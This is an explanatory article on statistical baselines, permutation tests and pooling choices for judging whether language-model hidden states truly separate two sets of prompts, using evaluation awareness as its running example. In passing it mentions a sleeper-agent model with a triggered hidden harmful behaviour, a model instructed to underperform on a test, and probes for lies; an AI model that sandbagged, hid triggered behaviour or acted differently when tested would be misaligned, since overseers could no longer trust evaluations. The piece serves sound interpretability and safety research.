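# Target, control and shuffled-label baselines for hidden-state geometry: telling real separation from artefacts of prompt structure

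## What it means for hidden states to separate two sets of prompts

A language model turns a text into numbers, passes them through a stack of layers, and turns the result into a prediction of what comes next. The intermediate numbers are its hidden states, or activations. For about a decade, researchers have trained small classifiers on hidden states to find out what information they contain. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the work on linguistic properties. Later studies look for harder properties, such as whether a statement is true or whether a prompt belongs to a test.

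Studies typically find that the hidden states from one set of prompts lie in a different region from those of another set. Researchers often take this separation as evidence that the model represents the property they had in mind when they assembled the sets. But the sets usually differ in other ways too, such as length, layout and opening words, and a flexible enough analysis will find a difference even in pure noise. A baseline is a comparison score that shows how much separation these other differences or noise could produce by themselves.

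Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the fact that a prompt is a test. She writes 50 target prompts presented as part of a test, such as "The following question is part of a test. Which river runs through Budapest?" She collects 50 control prompts that are ordinary requests, such as "Help me word an email to my landlord about the heating." She runs all 100 through the model and compares the two sets at every layer. This example has some obvious faults, which are deliberate.

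### From a prompt to a point

Before the model runs, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The list for Meta's Llama 3 models has 128,000 entries, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The 8-billion-parameter version has 32 layers and gives each token a vector of 4,096 numbers.

Each token starts with a stored vector, its embedding, which is the same wherever the token occurs. Every layer then updates the vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens in the prompt, and a feed-forward step (a small network that works on one token at a time) transforms the result. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this as a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, it amounts to:

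new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A hidden state is one such vector, for one token at one layer. Software libraries return hidden states in bulk. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes one set for the embeddings and one for each layer, each containing a vector for every token. The 8-billion-parameter Llama therefore has 33 sets, so a 20-token prompt yields about 2.7 million numbers.

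The question about Budapest and the request about the landlord have different numbers of tokens, so they produce different numbers of vectors, and the researcher can't compare the two prompts directly. Pooling is the rule that turns a prompt's many vectors into one. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three common rules. Last-token pooling keeps only the final token's vector, which can serve as a summary because it draws on everything earlier in the prompt. Mean pooling averages all the vectors, which dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry. Max pooling takes the largest value across all tokens in each of the 4,096 places, which preserves brief signals but gives outliers more influence.

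No rule is best in every case. In that paper's tests, the last token did best on sentences about environmental matters, and max pooling did best on social and governance matters. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found the last token better than max pooling for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three models they studied. Agarwal (2026), in *PoolBench*, compared 19 rules across 17 concepts using AUROC, the probability that a random prompt with the property scores above a random prompt without it, where 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The last token averaged 0.7640 and the best rule 0.7799. That gap is small partly because six of the concepts are easy under nearly any rule. On concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.042 to 0.113.

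The pooling method also determines which uninteresting differences between prompts affect the points. Under mean pooling, every target point in the invented study includes the vectors for the words "part of a test", so the two sets already differ at the embeddings, before the first layer. Under last-token pooling, the sets also differ at the embeddings, because every target prompt ends in a question mark and many control prompts end in a full stop.

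If every prompt instead ends in the same token, as chat templates usually ensure, all 100 embeddings at that position are identical and the AUROC there is exactly 0.5. Any separation at a later layer must then come from attention to earlier tokens, though it remains open which feature of those tokens is responsible. *StateSwap* (2026) shows this sort of progression in Qwen-2.5-7B. It compares hidden states at a marker in multiple-choice prompts under two framings, supporting answers and eliminating them. The two sets mix in the early layers, separate clearly in the middle and less well towards the end. Middle layers often separate prompts best. Across 35 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds that the best layer for telling test prompts from deployment prompts is a median of 46% of the way through the network.

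### Directions, probes and held-out prompts

At each layer the researcher now has 100 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The simplest way to measure the gap between the sets is the difference-of-means direction:

direction = average target point − average control point

Each prompt then gets a score, its position along that direction, and the sets separate to the extent that target prompts score higher than control prompts. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, the closest real counterpart to the invented study. They computed directions at all 80 layers from contexts that pointed to either testing or deployment. To classify a new prompt, they scored every token and averaged the scores, which is equivalent to mean pooling for this kind of score.

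A probe is a small classifier that predicts a prompt's label from its point. A linear probe multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. The difference-of-means direction can serve as a linear probe whose weights are computed directly from the averages. Training a probe instead means searching for the weights that produce the fewest errors, which lets the probe fit noise. With 4,097 adjustable values and only 100 points, a trained linear probe can nearly always separate the points perfectly, whatever the labels are.

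The standard remedy is to test on held-out prompts, which were not used to fit the direction or the probe. The researcher might fit on 40 prompts from each set, score the other 10, and rotate until every prompt has been held out once. A probe that has memorised its examples will then fall back towards chance. Held-out prompts don't catch every artefact, though. All 50 of her target prompts open with the same sentence, so a probe that responds to that sentence will do just as well on the held-out ones.

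### Target, control and shuffled labels

The researcher measures how far apart the target and control sets lie. This distance reflects everything that differs between the sets, so its meaning depends on the control prompts. Requests about landlords are poor controls for questions about rivers. A better control for the Budapest prompt would be "The following question is from my daughter. Which river runs through Budapest?", which has the same task, most of the same opening and roughly the same length. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs built this way. The two prompts in each pair share a task and match in style, length and topic, differing only in the wording that suggests a test or a real deployment.

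The shuffled-label condition reuses all 100 texts and their hidden states. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels "target" and "control" and repeats the analysis, so about half of the new "target" group consists of ordinary requests. The resulting score shows what her method yields when the labels are unrelated to the prompts. *StateSwap* includes a control of this kind, with random framing labels and every representation and projection setting held fixed.

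Shuffled labels are easy to confuse with scrambled text, a different control in which the researcher reorders the words or sentences of the prompts. Scrambling changes the model's input, so the researcher has to run the model again to collect new hidden states. Scrambling the words of the Budapest prompt keeps its vocabulary and roughly its length but destroys its meaning. If the sets still separate just as well after scrambling, the separation can't depend much on word order.

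| Comparison | Texts | Hidden states | Labels | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target against control | original | original | true | how far apart the two sets lie |
| Shuffled labels | original | original | random | what score the method gives when labels carry no information |
| Scrambled text | new word order | new | true | how much of the separation depends on order |

A confound is any feature, other than the property of interest, that differs between target and control prompts and could explain the separation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a dataset with an obvious confound. Every truthful reply follows the default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), and every false reply follows a system prompt that sets up a persona at odds with the facts. Most earlier lie-detection probes score between 0.86 and 0.94 AUROC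 on this dataset, but the system prompt alone is enough to classify every reply correctly. To fix this, the paper puts the honest reply and the lie after the same persona prompt.

Subject matter can also be a confound. The questions in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) fall into categories with correct-answer rates of 62.2%, 33.3% and 19.5%, so a probe that only detects the category will appear to tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all questions, the hidden states added 2.4 percentage points of accuracy over the strongest baseline built from prompt features. Within a single category, the gain was consistent with zero.

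### Four claims behind one plot

Suppose the researcher's plot shows two clean clusters at layer 14. A reader could take it as support for any of these claims:

1. The two sets differ by more than sampling noise, so another 50 prompts of each kind would separate too.
2. The sets differ in the named concept, here "this is a test", and that difference produces the separation.
3. The separation holds for new wordings, including tests that never use the word "test".
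4. The model uses the difference, so changing it inside the network would change what the model does.

Hidden states can reliably separate two sets of prompts even when the separation doesn't reflect the property being studied. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes sort prompts for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning with 100% accuracy at layer 32. None of 5,000 random relabellings does as well (p < 0.0002), so sampling noise can't plausibly explain the result. But the paper attributes the whole separation to task format, and its causal experiments find no functional link between the geometry and the model's reasoning.

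Testing on new wordings exposed a similar problem in evaluation awareness, a model's supposed ability to tell tests from real use. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat prompts of matched length. She then had another model rewrite ordinary prompts in the layout of a benchmark. The probe labelled 94.5% of these rewrites as evaluation, but none of her conversational evaluation prompts. The second result is weaker evidence because those prompts were opening turns from a dialogue dataset, used as a stand-in for conversational evaluations.

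Success on new wordings wouldn't have shown that the direction tracks the concept either. If tests tend to be longer than everyday requests, a direction that tracks length will still help separate tests phrased in new ways. Barez and colleagues recount a case where a direction's meaning is similarly uncertain. An earlier team had trained a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden harmful behaviour that a trigger sets off. They computed a direction from the answers "yes" and "no" to a question about doing something dangerous, and it picked out triggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%. The team attributed this to triggered and untriggered states lying so far apart that many directions would separate them. The direction can therefore work as an alarm, but its accuracy is weak evidence that it represents danger.

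Hidden states can separate two sets of prompts even if the model doesn't use the difference. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can contain leftover information that no later layer draws on. Researchers test whether the model uses the difference by steering, which means adding a direction to the hidden state while the model runs. When Nguyen and colleagues told their model to underperform on a test, steering it with their evaluation direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also reports almost no change in behaviour from adding such a direction at a single layer, but interprets this as a reason to intervene at several layers at once rather than as proof that the model ignores the signal. A high detection score also doesn't show which direction to use for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared detection and steering in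 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, and in 59 of them the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that worked best for detection.

Researchers disagree about which baseline supports which claim. Nguyen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.816 for their direction, against 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters, and concluded that the direction tracks evaluation awareness rather than spurious cues. Those comparisons do not meet Devbunova's standard, because neither length nor a character count captures the layout of a benchmark question. Other researchers rely mainly on comparisons with shuffled labels, untrained networks or simpler representations, and some accept a claim about what a model represents only after intervening on the hidden state has changed the model's behaviour.

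## The statistics of separation and the values they take when nothing differs

Several measures of separation commonly used on hidden states do not give zero when nothing differs, and the value is sometimes far from zero. A score therefore means little until one knows what noise alone would produce.

Suppose the researcher's 50 target prompts and 50 control prompts produce hidden states from the same normal distribution, so there is no effect to find. The distribution has 4,096 independent coordinates, each with variance 1. Real hidden states are not this simple, but the assumption makes the arithmetic easier. In the table, x is a target point, y is a control point, and x̄ and ȳ are their group averages.

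| Statistic | Formula | Meaning | Value when nothing differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between means | D² = ‖x̄ − ȳ‖² | how far apart the group centres lie | about 164 |
| Cosine similarity | a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), averaged over pairs of prompts | how closely two points agree in direction from the origin | the same within groups as between them, at any level up to nearly 1 |
| Silhouette score | (b − a) / max(a, b), averaged over points; a = mean distance to the point's own group, b = mean distance to the other group | whether points lie nearer their own group | about 0 |
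| Between-group to within-group variance | F = n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂) × (gap between mean scores)² / variance of scores within groups | the gap relative to the spread | about 1 along a direction chosen in advance, about 4,096 along the difference of means |
| Probe accuracy | correct labels / all labels | how often the probe is right | 0.5 on held-out prompts, 1 on training prompts |
| AUROC | share of target–control pairs in which the target scores higher, counting ties as half | how well the scores rank targets above controls | 0.5 on held-out prompts, 1 on training prompts |

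The 0.5 baseline for accuracy holds only when the groups are the same size. With 10 targets and 90 controls, a probe that labels everything "control" is right 90% of the time.

### Why noise makes distances larger

The average of 50 points never lands exactly on the true centre of the distribution. In each coordinate the error has a variance of 1/50, so the gap between the two averages has a variance of 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Squaring makes every error positive, which means that the errors add up across coordinates instead of cancelling, and 4,096 × 0.04 is about 164. For two groups with the same spread, the general rule is:

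expected D² = true squared distance + total variance × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The total variance is the sum of the coordinates' variances. If the researcher repeated her noise-only study many times, D² would average about 164 with a standard deviation of 3.6, so she would never see a value close to zero.

The excess depends on the number of prompts. If she adds another control set with just 10 prompts, its expected squared distance from the targets is 492, three times as large as for the original controls, and she might conclude that the new prompts are less like tests than the original ones. Unequal noise can cause the same kind of error. *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, which deals with patterns of brain activity, warns that when some conditions are noisier than others, the bias varies between distances and creates spurious structure. Everyday requests on varied subjects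 will probably be noisier, in this sense, than tests written to one template.

Statisticians have two fixes. Bai and Saranadasa proposed in 1996 to estimate the excess and subtract it. Chen and Qin (2010), in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing*, leave out the terms that cause it. Multiplied out, D² contains the product of every point with itself, and those products can't be negative. Without them, the statistic becomes:

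T = average of xᵢ·xⱼ over pairs of different targets + average of yᵢ·yⱼ over pairs of different controls − 2 × average of xᵢ·yⱼ

T equals the true squared distance on average, so in the noise-only study its mean is 0, again with a standard deviation of about 3.6.

Neuroscientists use a version called the cross-validated distance. The researcher would split her prompts into halves A and B, compute the difference between group averages in each half, and multiply the two differences together:

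cross-validated D² = (x̄_A − ȳ_A) · (x̄_B − ȳ_B)

Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam (2016), in *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*, show why this works. Each half of the data gives the true difference plus an error. The ordinary distance multiplies an error by itself, which always gives a positive number. Here the two errors come from separate data, so their product is negative as often as it is positive and averages to zero. Averaging over every possible split gives exactly T. Some estimates must be below zero, even though they estimate a squared distance. When the true distance is 0, the estimates spread symmetrically around 0, as *Inferring brain-computational mechanisms with models of activity measurements* points out.

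All this relies on the halves being independent. Diedrichsen and colleagues assume independence between separate scanning runs but not within a single run. Similarly, if the 50 test prompts were five questions with ten rewordings each, rewordings of the same question would land in both halves, and their shared error would bring the bias back. The researcher would need to keep all the rewordings of a question in the same half.

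Even with the bias removed, the squared distance can miss a large difference confined to one coordinate. If the target prompts are shifted by 0.1 in every coordinate, the true squared distance is 41, more than eleven standard deviations of T above zero. If they are instead shifted by 2 in a single coordinate, that coordinate alone would distinguish targets from controls with an AUROC of 0.92, but it adds only 4 to the squared distance, barely more than one standard deviation. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) calls Chen and Qin's statistic the standard benchmark for "dense" differences, meaning those spread over many coordinates.

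In thousands of dimensions, the silhouette score can be close to zero even when two groups separate well along one direction. With the shift of 0.1 in every coordinate, two target prompts lie about 90.5 apart on average, and a target and a control about 90.7. The silhouette score is therefore about 0.0025, which most readers would take as no separation. Yet a difference-of-means direction fitted on the same 100 prompts would separate new ones with an AUROC of about 0.98.

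Kernel and energy distances compare whole distributions, whereas D² compares only their centres. The energy distance is twice the average distance between a target and a control, minus the average distance between two targets, minus the average distance between two controls. The kernel version, called maximum mean discrepancy, replaces distance with a similarity function and reverses the signs. With a suitable similarity function, both are zero only if the two distributions are identical, so they can be above zero when one set of prompts is more scattered than the other, even if the centres coincide. They need the same correction as D², because the result is too high if the averages include each point paired with itself.

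### How random labels separate perfectly

A linear probe's ability to fit random labels is a more extreme version of this problem. A probe can always perfectly separate 200 randomly labelled points in 4,096 dimensions if the points are in general position, which here means that no point is a weighted sum of the others.

The result follows from a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one point at a time. Let C(p, N) be the number of ways to label p points in N dimensions that a flat boundary through the origin can separate. Now add a point. For some of the existing labellings, a separating boundary can pass right through the new point, and a slight nudge then puts that point on either side, so each of these labellings becomes two. Every other labelling allows only one label for the new point. Forcing the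 boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, N − 1) labellings double, which gives:

C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

Working this back to a single point, Orhan obtains:

C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

When p is no larger than N, the bracket contains every term of the binomial expansion and adds up to 2^(p−1), so C(p, N) is 2^p, the total number of labellings. A probe can therefore fit all of the roughly 1.6 × 10^60 labellings of 200 prompts. The researcher would need 8,192 prompts before half of the possible labellings became impossible to fit.

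Real data are not always in general position. For example, prompts that all end in the same token have identical last-token embeddings. After the first few layers, though, different prompts nearly always give different points, and the theorem is a reasonable guide.

A probe with 4,096 weights and only 200 conditions to meet can do more than split the groups perfectly. It can give every target a score of exactly +1 and every control a score of exactly −1, which statisticians call data piling. *Geometric Insights into Support Vector Machine Behavior using the KKT Conditions* (2017) notes that directions with this property exist once the number of dimensions reaches the number of points minus one. Along them, the variance within each group is zero, so the ratio of between-group to within-group variance is infinite.

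Even with the same prompts, that ratio depends heavily on how freely the analysis can choose a direction. In the noise-only study, adding up the variances over all 4,096 coordinates before dividing gives a ratio of about 1. Along the difference-of-means direction, the same data give about 4,096, and along a data-piling direction the ratio has no upper limit.

Plots mislead for the same reason. In the noise-only study, the group averages are √164, or about 12.8, apart, while each group has a standard deviation of about 1 along the line between them. A plot of the 100 prompts with the difference-of-means direction as the horizontal axis will therefore show two tight clusters separated by a wide empty band, whatever the vertical axis is. New prompts of both kinds would land in the empty band.

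Biologists and chemists have run into this problem repeatedly. Cardini, O'Higgins and Rohlf (2019), in *Seeing distinct groups where there are none*, found that a popular method that draws its axes through the group averages can show strikingly distinct groups in data that contain none. With only two groups, the method's single axis is the difference-of-means direction. *So you think you can PLS-DA?* tested a related method on random points with random labels, and the method readily found a perfect split once there were at least twice as many measurements as samples. The researcher has 41 coordinates for every prompt. Bevilacqua and Bro (2020), in *Can We Trust Score Plots?*, recommend plotting each point with a model fitted without it, which applies the idea of held-out prompts to plots.

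A principal component plot doesn't have this fault, because its axes are the directions of greatest variance, which don't depend on the labels. When a method does use the labels, a permutation test can allow for that by refitting the direction after every reshuffle, as *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) does.

### Shared components and large coordinates

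Two unrelated random points centred on the origin have a cosine similarity close to 0 in 4,096 dimensions, typically within 0.02 or so. Hidden states often don't centre on the origin. If every hidden state consists of the same large vector m plus its own variation, then the typical similarity between two of them is roughly:

cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + total variance)

If m is three times as long as the part that varies, this comes to 0.9. The question about Budapest and the email to the landlord would then have a similarity of 0.9 despite having nothing to do with each other. A high cosine between two prompts is therefore no evidence that the model treats them alike. The useful comparison is between the average within groups and the average between groups. (The average within groups has to leave out each prompt's similarity to itself, which is always 1.)

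Comparing the two group averages directly makes things worse. Averaging shrinks the individual variation but leaves m intact, so the cosine between the averages in this example is about 0.998 when nothing differs. Subtracting the overall mean first doesn't help either, because with groups of equal size the centred averages are exact opposites, and their cosine is −1 whatever the data look like. Centring is still sensible when comparing individual prompts.

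D² is built from differences, so the shared component cancels out, but the effect of a few coordinates with very large variance remains. Suppose three of the 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 1. They then supply 88% of the total variance, and the standard deviation of T rises from 3.6 to about 985. The shift of 0.1 in every coordinate, which was easy to detect before, can no longer be detected. Chen and Qin's significance test also depends on the variance not being concentrated in a few directions.

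*Beyond Scalars* (2026) argues that in real models, outlier dimensions with little bearing on predictions often dominate the raw hidden states, so a large distance between two states needn't mean a large change in meaning. *Meaning Contracts* (2026) makes a similar assumption and runs its comparisons both on raw hidden states and with the strongest directions removed.

The classic remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which shrinks each direction in proportion to how much the data vary along it:

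Mahalanobis D² = (x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. The researcher can't use her own estimate directly, because 100 prompts are far too few to determine a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, and the estimate has no inverse. Diedrichsen and colleagues blend the estimate with a version that ignores correlations between coordinates. *Meaning Contracts* keeps only the leading directions, 128 for mean-pooled hidden states and 256 for last-token ones. Its results are stable around those numbers, except that last-token states in Google's Gemma model need at least 512. *Beyond Scalars* instead weights each direction by its effect on the model's scores for the next word. All three methods are defensible, but they differ in which prompts they place close together, and the data alone don't show which is right.

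### Choosing the best layer

On held-out prompts, AUROC really does average 0.5 when nothing differs. But it scatters around 0.5, and with few prompts it scatters a lot. If the scores contain no ties, the standard deviation is:

√[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 × n₁ × n₂)]

When targets and controls do not differ, the AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.058 for 50 targets and 50 controls, and 0.13 for the 10 targets and 10 controls held out each time. Accuracy also varies widely in a sample that small. A probe that guesses at random gets at least 14 of 20 held-out prompts right about one time in 17.

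Two common practices turn this scatter into a higher score. One is folding, which means reporting 1 − AUROC whenever AUROC falls below 0.5. Folding is reasonable when nobody has specified which end of a direction should correspond to the targets, but it moves every score below 0.5 to the same distance above it. The other is scoring every layer and reporting the best. The table gives the average score under each practice when nothing differs, treating the 32 layers as independent.

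| What the researcher reports | 50 + 50 held-out prompts | 10 + 10 held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC at one layer, fixed in advance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same, folded | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Best of 32 layers | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Best of 32 layers, folded | 0.64 | 0.81 |

The bottom two rows are too pessimistic for a real model because they treat its 32 layers as independent. Each layer adds to the output of the one before, so neighbouring layers hold similar vectors. The true figure lies between the single-layer rows and the best-of-32 rows. That range is wide, which matters for any study that reports its best layer, including several on evaluation awareness.

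Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a prominent case of this inflation in a neighbouring field. The hypothesis holds that as neural networks grow, their representations converge, even between image models and text models. Researchers test it by scoring the similarity of every pairing of a layer in one model with a layer in the other, and often report the highest score. Two 32-layer models offer 1,024 pairings. The paper shows that the highest score can rise with the number of pairings even if the models have nothing in common. Correlation between layers slows this rise but does not stop it. The paper also shows that, for many similarity measures, the score between two unrelated representations grows with their width (the number of dimensions) relative to the number of samples, much as D² does.

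Their correction repeats the whole search, including the choice of the highest score, on data with the pairing between samples scrambled. With that correction, most of the apparent convergence in global similarity measures disappeared, but agreement about which items are each other's nearest neighbours remained. Their work compares models, but the argument about taking a maximum applies directly to comparing groups of prompts. A simpler safeguard is to choose the layer using one set of prompts and report the score on another.

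A layer chosen by maximising a statistic is harder to judge when the statistic's value in pure noise is unclear. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, gave models the same queries in several languages and computed two silhouette scores at each layer, one grouping hidden states by query and one by language. They chose the layer where the query score exceeded the language score by the most, which was an intermediate layer in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With more than two groups, the silhouette score compares each point's own group with the nearest other group, which pushes the score below zero in pure noise. This effect is stronger with many small groups (the queries) than with a few large ones (the languages), so the gap between the scores wouldn't be zero in noise either. The bias lowers the gap, so it works against the paper's claim that meaning dominates at the chosen layer. The paper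 also has a different kind of evidence: safety training built on that layer cut the average success rate of attacks on the model from 24.7% to 2.8%.

### When metrics disagree

Several recent studies have reached different conclusions about the same hidden states depending on the metric used. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* measured distances between prompts at each layer. Euclidean distances generally grew with depth for meaningful prompts, unrelated prompts and strings of random tokens. The paper attributes most of this growth to hidden-state vectors getting longer in later layers. Differences in topic and meaning appeared only when the hidden states were centred and compared by cosine similarity. Someone who plotted the raw distance between targets and controls could easily mistake this general lengthening for a concept forming in the later layers.

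Castillo, Torres Yévenes and Lanas (2026), in *From Direction to Magnitude*, report a sharper disagreement between angular and Euclidean tests. They asked whether a system prompt that gives the model an identity leaves a recognisable trace in its hidden states as it generates text. They compared it with a generic assistant prompt of the same length and a plain prompt of 26 tokens. For each run, they linked every hidden state to its nearest neighbours, chosen by either angle or Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and compared the shapes of the resulting networks. In the base version of Gemma-4-E4B, the angular test separated the identity prompt clearly (p = 0.002). In the instruction-tuned version, the angular test showed no significant separation (p = 0.439), while the Euclidean test was still below the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.042).

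Castillo and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning moved the identity signal out of the direction of the hidden states and into their length. The ordering of average lengths across the prompts also changed, which gives this some further support. But a p-value of 0.042 is weak evidence. The study uses five metrics on four models, and 20 independent tests of pure noise would produce at least one p-value that low more than half the time. The angular test may also have missed a remaining trace of the signal. The paper is a working draft, and for now it is better evidence that the choice of metric can decide the result than that the identity signal moved.

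The same metric can also give a significant result in one run and not in another. *From Prerequisites to Predictions* (2026) used prompts designed to induce three types of hallucination, with 15 prompts per type, and repeated the analysis 20 times. The length of the hidden states distinguished the types significantly in 3 of the 20 runs, with a median p-value of 0.26, and the maximum-similarity measure never did. A team that ran the analysis only once could have got one of those three runs and published a finding about length. The paper also counts prompts, not tokens, as its samples, because tokens from the same prompt resemble one another and counting them separately would inflate the sample size.

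Trying several metrics and reporting the one that works raises the chance level, just as searching over layers does. One way to avoid this is to judge metrics against something other than separation. *PersonaManifold* (2026) tested which distance between personas in a model's hidden states best predicts how similarly those personas behave. Geodesic distance, which follows the curved surface on which the points lie, beat straight-line distance by 5.1 to 6.1 percentage points across three models. Allowing for unequal variance, as the Mahalanobis distance does, accounted for 2 to 2.5 of those points. One of the behavioural measures used only the options the personas chose, so the test wasn't just checking one distance against another. No single correction was best throughout. Most of the gain came from allowing for unequal variance for professional personas, and from following the links between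 neighbouring points for fictional characters.

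## The case for shuffled-label baselines

The chance levels so far assume 4,096 independent coordinates with equal variance. Real hidden states violate that assumption, and a real analysis combines several steps, such as pooling tokens, scaling coordinates, fitting a probe and keeping the best layer. Researchers can't derive the chance score for such an analysis on paper, but they can estimate it by repeating the entire analysis on many sets of shuffled labels and averaging the scores.

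A shuffled-label baseline works even if the researcher doesn't know what is wrong with her method. Suppose she has 50 targets and 50 controls, and holds out one prompt at a time. Holding out a target leaves 49 targets and 50 controls, so a probe that has learned only which label is more common predicts "control" and is wrong. It is also wrong when she holds out a control, because targets are then more common. The probe gets 0% right, while random guessing would get 50%. Shuffling the labels gives her the correct baseline of 0%.

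Shuffling also exposes mistakes that raise the score. Suppose a researcher picks the 50 coordinates that differ most between all 50 targets and all 50 controls before holding any prompts out. The held-out prompts have then influenced the choice of coordinates, so the probe will score well above 0.5 even on pure noise. If she repeats the selection in every shuffle, the shuffled scores rise too. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires a run on random labels for this reason. A pipeline that scores above chance on random labels has a leak, usually in the scaling or in the way it divides prompts into folds (the groups held out in turn).

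### The permutation test

A permutation test turns these shuffled scores into a p-value. For the study of test prompts, it works like this:

1. Run the entire analysis with the true labels and record the final score, such as the AUROC at the best layer.
2. Reassign the 50 "target" and 50 "control" labels at random, leaving the texts and hidden states alone.
3. Repeat every step with the new labels. Divide the prompts into folds, scale the coordinates using the training prompts, fit the probe, score the held-out prompts at all 32 layers, and choose the best layer afresh.
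4. Record the score, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N shuffled scores.
5. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the true labels. Call this number b.

The p-value is then:

p = (1 + b) / (1 + N)

The best layer might be layer 14 with the true labels, layer 3 in the first shuffle and layer 27 in the second. This variation is intended, because the true-label score was also chosen as the highest across 32 layers.

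*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) shows how much the choice of layer can affect a shuffled-label baseline. Its probes predict correctness in medical question answering, with AUROCs between 0.710 and 0.770. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers is 0.488, which the paper treats as near chance. At the best layer, the shuffled scores average 0.557 across 16 combinations of model and writing style, and the highest is 0.622. The real scores exceed even that, but a real best-layer score of 0.60 would have looked respectable against the all-layer average despite being unremarkable against the best-layer one.

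With six prompts, it is possible to list every labelling by hand. Suppose a direction that the researcher fixed in advance gives three targets the scores 5, 6 and 7, and three controls the scores 1, 2 and 3. The averages are 6 and 2, so the difference is 4. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores to call targets, and they give these differences:

| Target average minus control average | Number of splits |
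|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 2.67 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 1.33 | 3 |
| 0.67 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 |
| below 0 | 9 |

Only the true split reaches 4. If the labels are unrelated to the scores, all 20 splits are equally likely, so the one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. The formula gives the same value, with N = 19 other splits and b = 0. This is the smallest p-value that three targets and three controls can give, so it would still be 0.05 if the targets had scored 500, 600 and 700.

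For some statistics, the smallest possible p-value is twice as high. The squared distance between the averages is 16 for both the true split and its mirror image, in which 1, 2 and 3 are the targets, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/20, or 0.10. The same is usually true of a trained probe, because it can learn the mirrored labels as easily as the true ones.

A hundred prompts can be split into two groups of fifty in about 10^29 ways, so researchers have to sample the splits at random. In *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, Phipson and Smyth (2010) trace the test to Ronald Fisher in 1935, who assumed every split would be included, and random sampling to Meyer Dwass in 1957. They also explain why the formula adds 1 to both counts. If the labels carry no information, the true labelling is equivalent to another random one, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among the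 N + 1 scores. The probability that b or fewer shuffles match or beat it is therefore (b + 1)/(N + 1).

Many researchers instead report b/N, which is too small. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/N makes a result significant whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time, in pure noise. It can also be exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple tests. If the researcher tested each of the 4,096 coordinates at all 32 layers with 1,000 shuffles per test, about 131 of those 131,072 tests would have a p-value of zero in pure noise. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) sets out the conditions under which the formula with the added 1 is exact. If the random draws can repeat a labelling, the formula gives a value slightly too high, which is the safer direction.

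The smallest p-value that N shuffles can produce is 1/(N + 1), so a p-value at that limit is a poor measure of how unusual a result is. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) tests models trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. In one comparison of Alzheimer's patients with healthy people, it reports p = 0.0099 from 100 shuffles. That is 1/101, so no shuffle reached the real score. The shuffled scores are more informative. The real AUROC was 0.860, while the shuffled ones averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114, so an AUROC of 0.65 would have been unremarkable in that study.

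### What has to go inside the loop

A researcher who wants to know whether the two sets differ needs to refit the probe in every shuffle, which tests whether any probe that beats chance can be learned. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) points out that fitting the probe once with the true labels and then shuffling only the labels of the held-out prompts tests a different hypothesis, namely that this particular probe does no better than chance.

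Braun measured a similar shortcut in simulations while developing a test for whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions in training. The test uses probes to compare hidden states for suspect and reference questions. When there was no real effect and the threshold was 5%, resampling the questions without refitting the probe produced false positives 3.0% to 8.7% of the time. Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe produced them 2.0% to 2.5% of the time.

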